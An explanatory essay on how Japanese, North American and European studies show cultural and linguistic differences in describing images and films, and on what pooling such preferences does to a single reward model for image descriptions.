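# Cultural differences in what counts as a good image description, and what they mean for a single reward model

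## What an image description is for and how a reward model learns to judge one

An image description is a text that says what an image shows. People write descriptions for web pages, archives and datasets, and vision-language models (AI models that take images and text as input and produce text) now write them too. To improve a model's descriptions, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them based on human preferences, and then use the scores to train the first model. The preferences come from raters who pick the better of two descriptions. Raters do not all want the same things from a description, and some of their disagreement follows differences in language and culture.

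A photograph of the Gion festival in Kyoto shows a woman in a blue cotton robe standing in front of a tall wooden float, in a street full of people and paper lanterns. One person describes it as "A young woman in a blue robe smiles and holds a fan." Another writes "Crowds fill a narrow street around a tall wooden float." A third writes "A woman at the Gion festival in Kyoto." All three are accurate, and which is best depends on the reader and the purpose as well as the photograph. The first suits a friend who sees the picture on the woman's own page, and the second suits a news story about crowding in the old city. The third is what a picture editor searching an archive needs, though a reader who has never heard of Gion would learn little from it about how the street looks.

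The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, makes the same point to people who write web pages. W3C's *The img element* gives several correct texts for one picture, the coat of arms of the Swiss municipality of Carouge. If the arms appear as a small icon beside the town's name, the text should be empty. If the icon stands for the town, the text should be "Carouge". In a passage about the arms themselves, the text should describe the lion sitting in front of a tree. In a detective story, it should describe the lion's S-shaped tail, because the plot depends on it. The rule is that replacing the image with the text should not change the meaning of the page.

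### Who uses descriptions

Image descriptions matter most to blind and partially sighted people, whose screen readers speak text aloud or turn it into braille and can present an image only if text comes with it. Microsoft Research's *Alt text that informs* reports interviews with 28 blind or low-vision people about images from seven kinds of source, from news sites to dating sites. For a person in a news photograph, participants might want the setting described. On a dating or social media site, they might want the person's appearance, including race, perceived gender and attractiveness. At least one participant wanted any text in the picture included for all seven sources, whereas eye colour and tattoos mattered for only one source. *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions* (Stangl, Verma and colleagues, 2021), also based on 28 interviews, argues that the source and the reader's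 goal together determine what belongs in a description.

Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, had people rate actual descriptions instead of interviewing them about what they want. They placed each of 18 images in three Wikipedia articles; an image of a church, for example, illustrated the articles on building material, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions without guidance on what to include. Sixteen blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people then rated descriptions inside the articles. Among the blind and low-vision raters, relevance to the article predicted the overall rating about as strongly as how well the text let them imagine the picture (regression coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42). If context had no bearing on quality, how well they could imagine the picture should have been enough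 to predict the rating. The blind and low-vision panel was small, but the sighted ratings showed the same effect of relevance.

The effect persists with recent models. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (2025) compared ordinary model descriptions with ones guided by blind people's questions about images. Human labelers preferred the guided version in 54.3% of 92 comparisons and the ordinary one in 20.7%. They typically chose the ordinary one when a broader description of the picture was more useful.

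A description used for search has different requirements. W3C's *Images Tutorial* notes that text lets search engines index an image. Someone searching for pictures of a festival depends on that text including the festival's name. But if the page already names the festival, W3C's guidance is to leave the name out of the image's text, since the reader already has it.

The third use is as training data. Image description systems learn from large collections of pictures with human-written texts, which researchers usually call captions. *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) proposes reserving "caption" for text that appears beside an image and adds to it, and using "description" for text that replaces the image. Most datasets don't make this distinction. Their annotators, the people paid to write or rate captions, typically see a picture without a surrounding page and have no particular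 reader in mind. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, cites one consequence, that models trained on conventional datasets did poorly on photographs taken by blind people.

### Four things that captions mix together

A caption shows what somebody wrote. It is only indirect evidence of what that person, or that person's culture, considers a good description, because three other factors also affect what people write.

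Pay and instructions shape what people write. Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, suggest that workers describing a dull picture look for anything to mention, because their work might be rejected if the caption is too general. A detail may appear in many captions for that reason.

Descriptions also depend on what people know. In the same study, English-speaking workers called a Dutch street organ an "unusual looking vehicle". They did not recognise the object, so their wording is not good evidence that they like vague descriptions. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the Gion festival cannot write the third description of the Kyoto photograph, whether or not they would like it when they read it.

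Languages also require speakers to express some things and make others awkward to express. An English writer has to choose between "lantern" and "lanterns", while a Japanese writer can leave the number open. Korean has elaborate honorifics that reflect social rank, and Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Culture is Everywhere* that a Korean answer can be correct and grammatical but still use the wrong level of politeness. Vocabularies differ too, and van Miltenburg and colleagues found no Dutch or German word for "tailgating", the American custom of picnicking in a stadium car park.

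The descriptions people judge to be good can differ from the ones they write. In the Wikipedia experiment, blind and low-vision raters tended to give longer descriptions higher marks. Sighted raters showed no such tendency, and sighted people write most descriptions. A model that imitated those writers would therefore miss what blind and low-vision readers wanted.

Only judgements bear directly on a description norm, which is a community's shared standard for what a description should mention, name, leave out or say politely. But judgements also depend on what raters know and how they use rating scales. A rater who does not know a festival cannot check whether a caption names it correctly, and may mark down the most informative text. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores.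 Asking which of two descriptions is better avoids much of this scale problem, because even a rater who rarely uses the ends of a scale has to pick one.

The causes of variation are more numerous. Van Miltenburg and colleagues list six, and say the list is not exhaustive:

- Task design: the instructions, examples and layout that the workers see.
- Audience: who the writer thinks will read the text, and for what.
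- Individual and demographic factors, including taste. In a pilot study for *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), blind and low-vision participants remained divided over detail and brevity through two rounds.
- Background knowledge, which depends on education and on where a person lives or has lived.
- Language, in the way it packages information.
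- Culture, through the social perspective that a group shares.

Their own comparison of Dutch, German and English captions could address only the last three, because testing the effect of task or audience would have meant changing the instructions, and they had no personal data about the workers. They also describe their explanations as hypotheses formed after the fact, and the same caution applies to most comparisons of existing captions.

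Art history offers another way to sort descriptions. In 1939 Erwin Panofsky divided the interpretation of pictures into three levels, which librarians later adapted for indexing images. At the lowest level, pre-iconography, a viewer names the objects, events and mood. Iconography uses cultural knowledge to identify them more specifically. Iconology interprets the significance of the whole. Panofsky's example was an acquaintance lifting his hat. Anyone can see the movement and perhaps sense the man's temper, but only someone who knows the custom sees a greeting. The descriptions of the woman with the fan and the crowded street are both pre-iconographic, while the one that names Gion is iconographic. Naming the festival requires cultural knowledge, whereas two people with the same knowledge may choose differently between describing the woman and describing the street.

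### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with preference pairs. A rater sees an image, a request such as "describe this picture", and two answers, and picks one. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) represents each training item as an image, a query, two answers and a label for the chosen one. In this basic form, the item doesn't record why the rater chose that answer or who the rater was.

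The reward model reads the image, the request and one answer, and returns a single number r. Developers usually build it from an existing language or vision-language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a score where the original would output words. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two descriptions A and B of the same image, the probability that a rater prefers A is

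P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If descriptions A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. That constant can differ from image to image, so if a description of one photograph scores 0.8 and a description of another scores 0.6, the first is not necessarily better.

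Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty, or loss, for each pair is −log P(chosen over rejected). It is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen description one point above the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point below, in which case the training step pushes the two scores towards the right order. Suppose 100 raters compare the description that names the festival (A) with the one about the woman (B), and 70 choose A. The total loss is smallest when the model predicts 70%, which means r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The result is the same whether all the raters were mildly undecided or 70 came from a community that always wants the festival named and 30 from one that never does. Pooled comparisons give no neutral "human preference", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, and the resulting ranking can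 follow the Borda count, a voting rule that nobody chose.

The reward model also learns whatever else separates chosen from rejected texts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of scorer the standard design for vision-language models. They trained one to score human captions above a model's captions of the same images, but the two sets differed in author, length and style as well as in accuracy. The scorer did worse than chance on a standard test of reward models and gave higher scores to captions with more invented content. Training on pairs that differed in a single fact, such as a red fence changed to blue, gave better results. Similarly, if the captions that one country's raters prefer happen to be longer, a reward model can learn to reward length, even though length was not why the raters chose them.

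Once trained, the reward model stands in for the raters. In the simplest use, a vision-language model writes several descriptions of an image and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes descriptions, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise is

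average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger β keeps the model closer to its old habits. This step can turn a modest majority into a near-uniform habit. At the exact optimum, the odds of writing A rather than B equal the starting odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). With the 70-to-30 split above and β = 0.1, that factor is about 4,800. A model that began by writing the two descriptions equally often would name the festival practically every time, although three raters in ten preferred the other text. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move in that direction.

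Some developers skip the special scoring layer and prompt a general model to compare or grade the answers in words. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts these "generative" judges as reward models alongside the scalar kind. Such a judge may need no preference pairs of its own, in which case its standard for a good description comes from its earlier training and the prompt.

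### Language as a stand-in for culture

Most of the available evidence sorts people by language, because every caption is written in one. Country, region, religion and schooling appear in the data only if someone records them. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) illustrates what sorting by language misses. In its example, a question in Spanish might come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who share most of a language but differ in beliefs about health, clinical norms and resources. Zhang and colleagues' test of reward models covers ten cultures, and its results table labels each by language, with one column each for English, Spanish and Arabic.

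Judgements can differ even among people using the same language. Oh and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, all working in English, disagreed significantly about what counts as hate speech. Hate speech is a more charged subject than a street scene, so disagreement about image descriptions may not be as large, but an "English" reward model would still average over it.

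A language label can also hide how few people wrote the captions. Van Miltenburg and colleagues restricted their Dutch captioning job to workers in the Netherlands, which fixed the country, but only 72 people wrote all 10,070 valid captions. A habit shared by a few prolific workers could be mistaken for a trait of Dutch.

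## Retelling an underwater scene in Japan and North America

Psychologists running an experiment can choose the pictures, instructions and writers, whereas researchers comparing existing captions usually have to accept those in the datasets. Several psychologists have compared how Japanese and North American people describe the same scene. In the best-known experiment, from 2001, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett had Japanese and American students watch animated underwater scenes and report from memory what they had seen.

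The eight scenes each lasted 17 to 20 seconds and played twice, Masuda explains in *The "Michigan Fish" Task*. The focal objects were large, bright fish that moved about. The context was everything else, including smaller animals, rocks, plants and the colour of the water.

To compare the reports, the psychologists split them into units of roughly one word and sorted these into foreground and background. Senzaki, Masuda and Ishii reused the scheme in *When Is Perception Top-Down and When Is It Not?* (2014), which gives examples. "Red fish was swimming around" has three units (a colour, an object and a behaviour), all foreground. A Japanese sentence meaning that fish were swimming in blue water has four, two in the background ("blue" and "in the water") and two in the foreground ("fish" and "were swimming").

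The Japanese students said more about the background than the Americans did, but published summaries differ on how much more. Tajima and Duffield (2010), in *Japanese Versus Chinese Differences in Picture Description and Recall*, give about 50% more statements about the background and 70% more about inert objects. A textbook chapter, CUNY's *Culture and Vision*, gives 60% more for stationary objects and background elements combined, so the figures may only differ because the statements were grouped differently. The chapter reports a larger gap for relationships and actions, such as a frog climbing on the weeds, which the Japanese students were twice as likely to describe. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) add that these included relationships among background elements, as well as between the fish and the background. Americans opened with the focal fish, while Japanese students were much more likely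 to open with the setting, for example by saying that there was a pond.

The students then took a recognition test, in which they saw pictures of objects and judged whether each had appeared in the animations. Some objects had their original background, and others had a new or neutral one. Changing the background hurt the Japanese students' recognition of the focal fish more than the Americans', but the Japanese students were better at recognising features of the background.

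The students had already described the scenes before this test, and describing a fish together with its surroundings might have linked the two in memory. A follow-up experiment avoided this problem by not asking for descriptions. Students looked at pictures of animals for five seconds each and rated how much they liked them. They then judged which animals they had seen before, with instructions to ignore any change of background. Masuda reports that both groups made more mistakes when a familiar animal appeared against a new background, and that the effect was stronger among the Japanese students.

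Nisbett and three colleagues offered a general explanation in *Culture and systems of thought* (2001). They describe East Asians as "holistic", meaning that they attend to the whole field and look there for the causes of events, and Westerners as "analytic", meaning that they attend mainly to an object and its category. They speculate that the two styles grew out of different social systems.

The account covers much more than description. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged whether a rod inside a tilted frame was vertical. The frame influenced Asian participants more than European Americans. In another experiment, students watched pairs of short film clips and wrote down what had changed. Japanese students noticed more changes in the background and in a machine's position, whereas Americans noticed more changes in the machine's features, such as a car's colour. Participants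 gave something close to an image description only in the underwater experiment.

### Looking at a scene and preparing to describe it

The Japanese students may have seen the scenes differently, or seen the same things and chosen to report different ones. To find out, Senzaki and colleagues tracked students' eyes in two experiments. They modified the underwater scenes by strengthening the focal fish's colours and adding quick movements.

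In the first, 35 European Canadian and 34 Japanese students only watched. Both groups looked mostly at the fish, and the small difference in how they divided their time between fish and background was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A pilot study with another 64 students also found no significant difference.

In the second experiment, 31 European Canadians and 35 Japanese students watched the same scenes, but knew beforehand that they would have to describe each one for a minute in as much detail as possible. This time the Canadians spent more time than the Japanese students looking at the fish and less time looking at the background, though both groups spent most of their time on the fish. Compared with the students who had simply watched, the Japanese students spent less time on the fish and more on the background. The Canadians also looked at the background more, but their time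 on the fish did not change significantly.

The cultural gap was significantly larger when students expected to describe the scene (p < 0.02). The psychologists tested this directly because one significant result and one non-significant result do not show that two experiments differ. The eye tracker recorded these differences while each scene was playing, before the student began to describe it, so choice of words alone can't explain them. A fixed difference in how the two groups see can't explain them either, since the gap changed with the task. The students seem to have looked for what they expected to describe.

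Their descriptions followed the earlier pattern, with the Japanese students mentioning more background and less about the fish. A Canadian student reported four fish that went from left to right. A Japanese student wrote of the same kind of scene, "In the river, from the left, large fish were swimming" (translated). The total number of units did not differ significantly between the groups, so the Japanese students did not mention more background simply because they said more overall. A captioning system trained on these retellings could learn a different balance of fish and background for each language, even if all its captions were the same length.

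Senzaki and colleagues argue that the need to tell a story in a culturally familiar way directs where people look. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.61 across all 66 students between looking at the background rather than the fish and talking about the background. Part of that correlation comes from the difference between the groups, since the group that looked more at the background also talked more about it. Within each group the correlation was weaker, at 0.35 among the Japanese students and 0.26 among the Canadians, and only the first was significant. A statistical model in which description style explains the difference in gaze fitted better than the reverse, but the reverse also fitted to some extent. The psychologists accept that their data cannot show which causes which.

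A simpler possible explanation for the lack of a difference in plain viewing is that everyone looks at a bright fish that suddenly moves. The psychologists had chosen such fish on purpose, so their result does not show that Japanese and Canadian people look at every picture in the same way. In 2005, Hannah Chua, Julie Boland and Nisbett had reported that American and Chinese participants looked at still photographs differently. *Differences in Sequential Eye Movement Behavior between Taiwanese and American Viewers* describes the participants as European American and international Chinese graduate students, and one of the photographs as showing a fighter jet above mountains. Scientific American's *Americans and Chinese Differ in Their World View* presented the finding as a difference in "what they actually see".

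Other eye-tracking researchers have disputed how large the effect is. Senzaki and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the pictures, because each team used its own and the effect sizes are hard to compare. Their second experiment is more relevant to image description, because an annotator always looks at a picture knowing they will have to describe it.

### Japanese culture or the Japanese language

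Comparisons of Japanese students with Americans or Canadians can't separate the effects of language and culture, because each group used its own language. The linguists Tajima and Duffield think language explains more. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence and modifiers before the words they modify, so speakers who want to mention the setting normally have to do so before the main point. English speakers can begin with the fish and add the pond afterwards. On this view, Japanese speakers open with the pond largely because of grammar, so the order is weak evidence of what drew their attention.

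The linguists also suggest that people who must always mention context first come to attend to it habitually, even when they are not speaking. To test this, they added Chinese speakers. Chinese verbs come before their objects, as in English, but Chinese nouns come after their modifiers, as in Japanese. Chinese speakers should respond like Japanese speakers if a shared East Asian culture is responsible, but closer to English speakers if grammar is.

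The experiments involved 43 Japanese speakers at Keio University, 33 English speakers at the University of Sheffield and 44 Chinese speakers at a language school in Japan. They wrote about three illustrations from children's books, explaining when, where and why the events were happening, and then described three colour photographs. Afterwards they judged whether each of 40 small fragments came from a picture they had seen, and answered 12 questions about details, such as the colour of a balloon on a beach.

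| Average per participant in Tajima and Duffield's experiments | Japanese | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with some context before the main event (out of 3) | 2.86 | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Peripheral items mentioned in the photographs | 15.05 | 3.43 | 7.48 |
| Peripheral items per 100 central items | 213 | 83 | 112 |
| Fragments judged correctly (out of 40) | 31.40 | 22.07 | 26.79 |
| Questions answered correctly (out of 12) | 8.02 | 6.18 | 5.70 |

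The Japanese speakers mentioned more context than the English speakers, so the original finding also holds for new pictures and for writing. The Chinese speakers did not share this pattern. They came between the other two groups in the stories but mentioned the fewest peripheral items in the photographs. Because they wrote less overall, the linguists also compared peripheral with central items, and by that measure the Chinese and English speakers did not differ significantly.

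This is strong evidence against treating "East Asian" as a single style of description. The evidence that grammar explains the differences is weaker, because China and Japan also differ in schooling and much else. The Chinese participants were also language students living abroad, while the others were at universities in their own countries. Grammar also doesn't explain why the Chinese speakers recognised significantly fewer fragments than the English speakers, even though Chinese shares more with Japanese than English does. A better test would include Turkish speakers, because Tajima and Duffield class Turkish with Japanese for word order, and Turkey is not associated with a Confucian tradition.

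Senzaki and colleagues tried to remove the effect of word order by scoring the whole first sentence of each description. A first sentence that mentioned both a fish and the sea around it earned one point for the fish and one for the background, whichever came first. Over eight scenes, Japanese students mentioned the background in their first sentence 4.57 times on average and Canadians 2.74 times. For the fish, the averages were 3.09 and 4.93. Word order within a sentence can't produce that difference, but a wider Japanese habit of leading up to the main point over several sentences could, and the psychologists say they have not fully ruled out an effect of language. They also point to experiments with bilingual people, including one by Ji and colleagues, in which both culture and the language of the task had an effect.

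The cause of the difference matters to anyone collecting captions. If the cause is grammar, Japanese speakers might show less of the difference when they write in English, while captions translated from Japanese would keep the emphasis that the grammar produced. If the cause is culture, the emphasis should persist in both cases.

### Streets and conversations with parents

Surroundings might also teach people to notice context. Miyamoto, Nisbett and Masuda tested this idea in *Culture and the Physical Environment* (2006), using randomly sampled pictures of small, medium and large cities in Japan and the United States. The Japanese scenes contained more elements and were more ambiguous, by people's ratings and by objective measures. The psychologists then showed each participant a series of scenes from one of the two countries. Those who saw the Japanese scenes noticed more changes in the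 context of other pictures than those who saw the American ones, whichever country the participants came from.

Ueda and Komiya (2012), in *Cultural Adaptation of Visual Attention*, looked for the same effect in eye movements. They showed participants neutral pictures, such as a dog in a park, then Japanese or American scenes, and then neutral pictures again. After the Japanese scenes, participants' eyes ranged over a wider area and settled less on the central object. Their eye movements did not change significantly after the American scenes. Both experiments measured attention shortly after people saw a set of pictures, and a lifetime in a Japanese city might have a larger or different effect. Still, the experiments show that attention to context can shift quickly, which does not fit well with the idea that cultural styles of attention are ancient and fixed.

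If Japanese street scenes contain more things, a caption of a Tokyo street may mention more than a caption of an Ohio street, whoever writes it. Researchers can separate the effect of the scene from the effect of the writer's culture only by comparing descriptions of the same pictures. Other researchers have since used captions to check whether Japanese street scenes do contain more.

Children seem to pick up the describing habit gradually. In *The Communication of Culturally Dominant Modes of Attention from Parents to Children* (2016), Senzaki, Masuda and colleagues studied Canadian and Japanese parents and children as they described scenes together. Descriptions differed by culture among children aged seven to nine but not among those aged four to six. This fits the idea that children learn from adults what is worth mentioning. But children also start school and learn to write at about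 that age, so they may not learn it only from talking with their parents. The timing is also uncertain, because Imada, Carlson and Itakura reported in 2013 that differences in sensitivity to context are already evident in early childhood.

### Objections to the holistic and analytic account

According to this account, people who depend closely on others learn to watch their surroundings, while people who act more independently can concentrate on objects. Tajima and Duffield object that nobody has explained how these social differences lead to differences in attention. They also think the account exaggerates how alike people are within each region, and ask how it would apply to an individualistic business graduate from Taiwan.

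Its picture of Japanese society is also disputed. In *Time to rethink the common view*, Matsumoto (2018) endorses a review by Takano and Osaka which concludes that the data do not support calling the Japanese typically collectivist and Americans typically individualist. If they are right, the proposed cause of the difference in attention is doubtful, though the difference could still be real and have another cause.

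Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception* raises a different complaint, about the word "perception". It asks which stage of vision Nisbett and Masuda mean when they write of cultural variation in "basic visual processes". It sees no plausible reason to expect cultural differences in an early stage such as detecting the orientation of an edge. The eye-tracking results concern only a much later stage, deciding where to look next.

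The range of participants is also narrow, since most of the experiments tested university students. Masuda, Batdorj and Senzaki (2020), in *Culture and Attention*, point out that few studies in this field have gone beyond the G7 and G20 countries. The "East Asian" participants have often been Japanese or Chinese students, and the "Western" participants have often been students at American or Canadian universities. These experiments give no basis for predicting how someone in Kenya or Peru would describe the underwater scene.

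### From a habit to a norm

The finding that has held up best is that Japanese students describing a scene give more of the description to its setting than English-speaking students do, and often mention the setting sooner. This finding is about the students' habits, since no experimenter in this line of work asked them which description they thought was better.

The eye-tracking results suggest a norm, because the difference grew when students knew they would have to tell somebody what they had seen. They may have been trying to meet a shared expectation of what a description should contain, or they may have been following the routines of their language, with no view about how others should describe the scene. A person who habitually begins with the river would not necessarily give a lower rating to a description that begins with the fish.

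An experimenter could test whether readers prefer descriptions that match their own group's habit by giving Japanese and Canadian readers two accurate, equally long descriptions of the same scene, one mostly about the fish and the other mostly about the river. If each group preferred the version closer to its own habit, a reward model trained on both groups would learn from conflicting norms. If both groups preferred the same version, a model that copied each group's habit would give one of them the version it liked less. The result might also depend on the reader's purpose. The students did not have to consider this, because they were asked for as much detail as possible and were not told who the reader would be.

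## Audio description and the attempt at one European standard

Audio description is spoken description of film, theatre or art for blind and partially sighted people. In a film, the describer usually has to fit it between lines of dialogue, which may leave only a few seconds to describe a face or a street. Unlike the students who retold the underwater scenes, describers know who will be listening, and many work from written guidelines on what to mention and how to phrase it.

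In the 2000s, only a few European countries had guidelines for audio description. Vercauteren (2007), in *Towards a European guideline for audio description*, reported that international organisations had been calling for a shared one since the turn of the century. A shared guideline might make quality more consistent, and companies might be able to translate existing scripts, mainly from English, instead of writing new ones in each language. Both approaches seemed more likely to work if people in different countries described a film in roughly the same way. To test this, a group of researchers used a film that linguists had made thirty years earlier.

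### The Pear film

The linguist Wallace Chafe wanted to study how people put remembered events into words. His team found no suitable film, so they made one at Berkeley in 1975. It has sound but no dialogue. According to UC Santa Barbara, the film lasts six minutes, and researchers showed it to speakers of many languages, who then said what had happened in it.

A man on a ladder picks pears, and another man leads a goat past. A boy arrives on a bicycle, takes one of the three baskets and rides off. He passes a girl on another bicycle, loses his hat, hits a rock and falls. Three boys help him pick up the pears, one of them returns his hat, and he gives them three pears. The picker climbs down, notices that a basket is missing, and watches the three boys walk by, eating their pears.

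Viewers have to decide for themselves whether the boy stole the basket, what made him fall, and whether the goat is worth mentioning.

Tannen's *A comparative analysis of oral narrative strategies*, published in Chafe's 1980 collection *The Pear Stories*, compared how 20 young women in Greece and 20 in the United States retold a film aloud. Chmiel and Mazur reproduce her counts in *Percepcja filmu a ogólnoeuropejskie standardy audiodeskrypcji*. Sixteen Americans but only five Greeks used the word "film" or a synonym. When describing a fall in the film, thirteen Americans mentioned the girl, the hat and the rock, compared with four Greeks. Seven Greeks mentioned only the girl. Tannen called this "interpretive omission", meaning that the speaker leaves out whatever she thinks had no bearing on the event.

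Tannen concluded that the two groups differed in their conventions about the appropriate way to tell a story, not in their underlying cognitive processes. These conventions are close to description norms, although she inferred them from the stories themselves.

### The Pear Tree Project

The Pear Tree Project, partly funded by the European Union, repeated the experiment in 11 countries between 2008 and 2010. It covered Afrikaans, Catalan, Dutch (in Belgium), French, German, Greek, Italian, Polish, Spanish, and the English of Britain, Ireland and the United States. Each group had about 20 people, mostly women aged 17 to 25. They watched the film once and wrote down what they had seen. The written instructions did not mention blind people, and the Polish students were asked to write as if for a friend who had not seen the film.

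The researchers translated the texts into English and coded them for 12 features, following Tannen's analysis. These included single words, verb tense, phrases such as "we see", and explanations of the characters' actions. Iwona Mazur and Agnieszka Chmiel, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, compared the results in DTV4All's *Final Report on Pilot Services* (2010). A later article, *Towards common European audio description guidelines* (2012), describes the method as lexical, discourse and narrative analysis.

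| Share of texts in the Pear Tree Project | All groups | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the word "film" or "movie" | 37% | Polish and Spanish, 55% | German, 17% |
| Refer to the viewer or the filming ("we see") | 59% | Polish, 85% | British English, 15% |
| Keep to the present tense | 48% | Dutch, 88% | French, German and Greek, 25% |
| Call the taking of the basket theft | 42% | Catalan, 75% | Polish, 10% |
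| Treat the gift of pears as thanks | 57% | British English, 82% | German, 36% |

Some differences have a simple linguistic cause. One of the three boys plays with a bat that has a ball attached by a string, and Dutch was the only language in the project with a simple word for this toy. The Dutch texts referred to it 22 times and the Spanish texts once. But 14 of the 20 Polish women found a way to describe it without such a word. Groups that shared a language also differed, with 15% of the British texts referring to the viewer or the filming, compared with half of the Irish and American ones.

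The differences between groups were statistically significant for ten of the twelve features. DTV4All treats the other two, mentions of the man with the goat and descriptions of the picker's discovery, as similar enough across groups to generalise about, but neither generalisation is well supported.

According to the report, 43% of all texts and 50% of the Polish ones mentioned the man with the goat, but Chmiel and Mazur write that all 20 Polish women mentioned him. The published percentages are consistent with mistakenly using the total number of texts in place of the number that left him out, and the same mistake reproduces the published test result (p = 0.77). With the mistake corrected, about 74% of all texts mentioned him, from 40% of the Greek texts to all the Dutch, German and Polish ones, and the difference between groups is highly significant (p < 0.001).

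For the picker's discovery, the report gives p = 0.57 in one place and 0.057 in another. The percentages fit the second figure, which is just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Either way, with groups this small, the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that people describe the scene in the same way.

The project also shows how unstable such comparisons can be. Tannen's Greek speakers used 14 different terms for the three boys and her American speakers used seven, but in the Pear Tree Project the Greeks used three and the Americans 16. The share of Americans who mentioned that they were describing a film fell from 80% to 42%. Tannen's participants spoke, while the later ones wrote. Her American group came from Berkeley and the later one from Brownsville, Texas, and the studies were three decades apart. Any of these differences could explain the change, so twenty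 students from one university are a weak basis for conclusions about a national style.

Mazur and Chmiel concluded that the differences were too large to support similar recommendations across countries. They still thought common European guidelines were possible, as long as the guidelines allowed for differences in language, culture and the preferences of blind audiences in each country. They said much the same about translating scripts. They offered this answer as an assumption that did not depend on their findings, and called for research with blind and partially sighted people.

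The findings could not have settled the matter, because the project measured the habits of untrained sighted writers. A professional can learn a rule that goes against habit, as journalists do when they adopt a newspaper's house style.

The Polish study shows how easily a habit can become a recommendation. British guidance favours repeating characters' names for clarity, whereas Polish writers learn to avoid repetition. Chmiel and Mazur therefore suggest that Polish audio description should use clear synonyms, noting that the Polish women used nine terms for the three boys. But the ordinary word for "boys" accounted for 83 of the 96 references. Polish style may still favour synonyms, but these texts are weak evidence of that.

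### Describing a face or naming the feeling

The longest-running dispute among describers is about whether to interpret what they see. A describer who aims to be objective reports only what is visible, such as a woman's raised eyebrows. A subjective description interprets the expression, for example by saying that she is surprised.

American practice has favoured the objective approach. Mazur and Chmiel's *Audio Description Made to Measure* cites the American describer Joel Snyder, who holds that a blind viewer is entitled to be "as clueless as the sighted one". British guidance from 2000 also warned against interpreting events, but allowed a little extra explanation where it helped. For important moments, the German describers Elmar Dosch and Bernd Benecke recommended replacing "He looks at her nervously" with details such as narrowed eyes, flushed cheeks and pressed lips. They conceded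 that the gaps in dialogue are often too short for this.

Supporters of objective description argue that listeners should be able to draw their own conclusions, without a describer who patronises them or gets the scene wrong. One practical objection is that listeners have to work out an expression from a list of muscle movements while following the plot, whereas sighted viewers see the whole face at once. Raised eyebrows, for example, can go with anxiety, relief or surprise, depending on the rest of the face. Pilar Orero and Gert Vercauteren, whose work Mazur and Chmiel cite, argue that some emotions are recognisable enough for the describer simply to name them.

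The boundary between objective and subjective description is also hard to draw. The British guidance listed "anxiously" and "jovially" among adverbs that are specific enough to use, although both attribute a feeling to the character. Mazur and Chmiel propose a scale instead of two categories, and use the Pear Tree texts to decide where descriptions belong on it. About 41% of the texts described the picker's emotions or reaction, most often as surprise, so Mazur and Chmiel recommend naming the surprise. Only about 2% explicitly judged the boy morally for taking the basket, so they advise describers not to do this.

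Mazur and Chmiel's advice about the basket shows a problem with pooling. They recommend saying neutrally that the boy takes it, as 54% of all the texts did, while 42% described him as stealing it. But most texts described it as stealing in five of the 11 groups with data for this scene: Catalan, French, Spanish, British and Italian. Pooled preferences could hide the same split if people prefer the wording they used.

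The views of people with sight loss don't easily settle how subjective a description should be either. In Mazur and Chmiel's survey of 18 of them, 71% liked descriptions with evaluative adjectives, but 54% said that they did not accept subjective interpretation in general. Most considered "smart clothes" objective and "sexy brunettes" subjective. Asking people for a rule may therefore give a different answer from asking them about particular wording.

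### Chinese and European guidelines

Objectivity is also the main point on which Chinese and European guidelines differ, according to *When East Meets West* (Tor-Carroggio and Vercauteren, 2020). The study draws on three unpublished documents that organisations in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai use to train describers, and on interviews with people who had drafted them. The two sets of guidelines largely agree on content. Under both, describers should cover the characters, their actions, the place and the time, and avoid speaking over dialogue.

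All three Chinese documents require objectivity. Under the Shanghai rules, if a woman's face is covered in tears, the describer should say "tears roll down her cheeks" and not "she is devastated". The ADLAB project's 2015 European guidelines allow "her eyes open wide", "she is amazed" or a combination of the two. But the Shanghai rules also permit words such as "handsome" when time is short.

At least two of the three documents owe their position partly to foreign models, so this does not appear to be a contrast between Chinese and European taste. The Shanghai group debated at length whether description should be objective, and settled the question by following Netflix's style guide. The woman who wrote the Guangzhou guidelines learned from a Hong Kong expert who had trained in the United States. She considers objectivity a Western idea that China should adopt, and says that Chinese audiences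 are still used to describers who act more like commentators.

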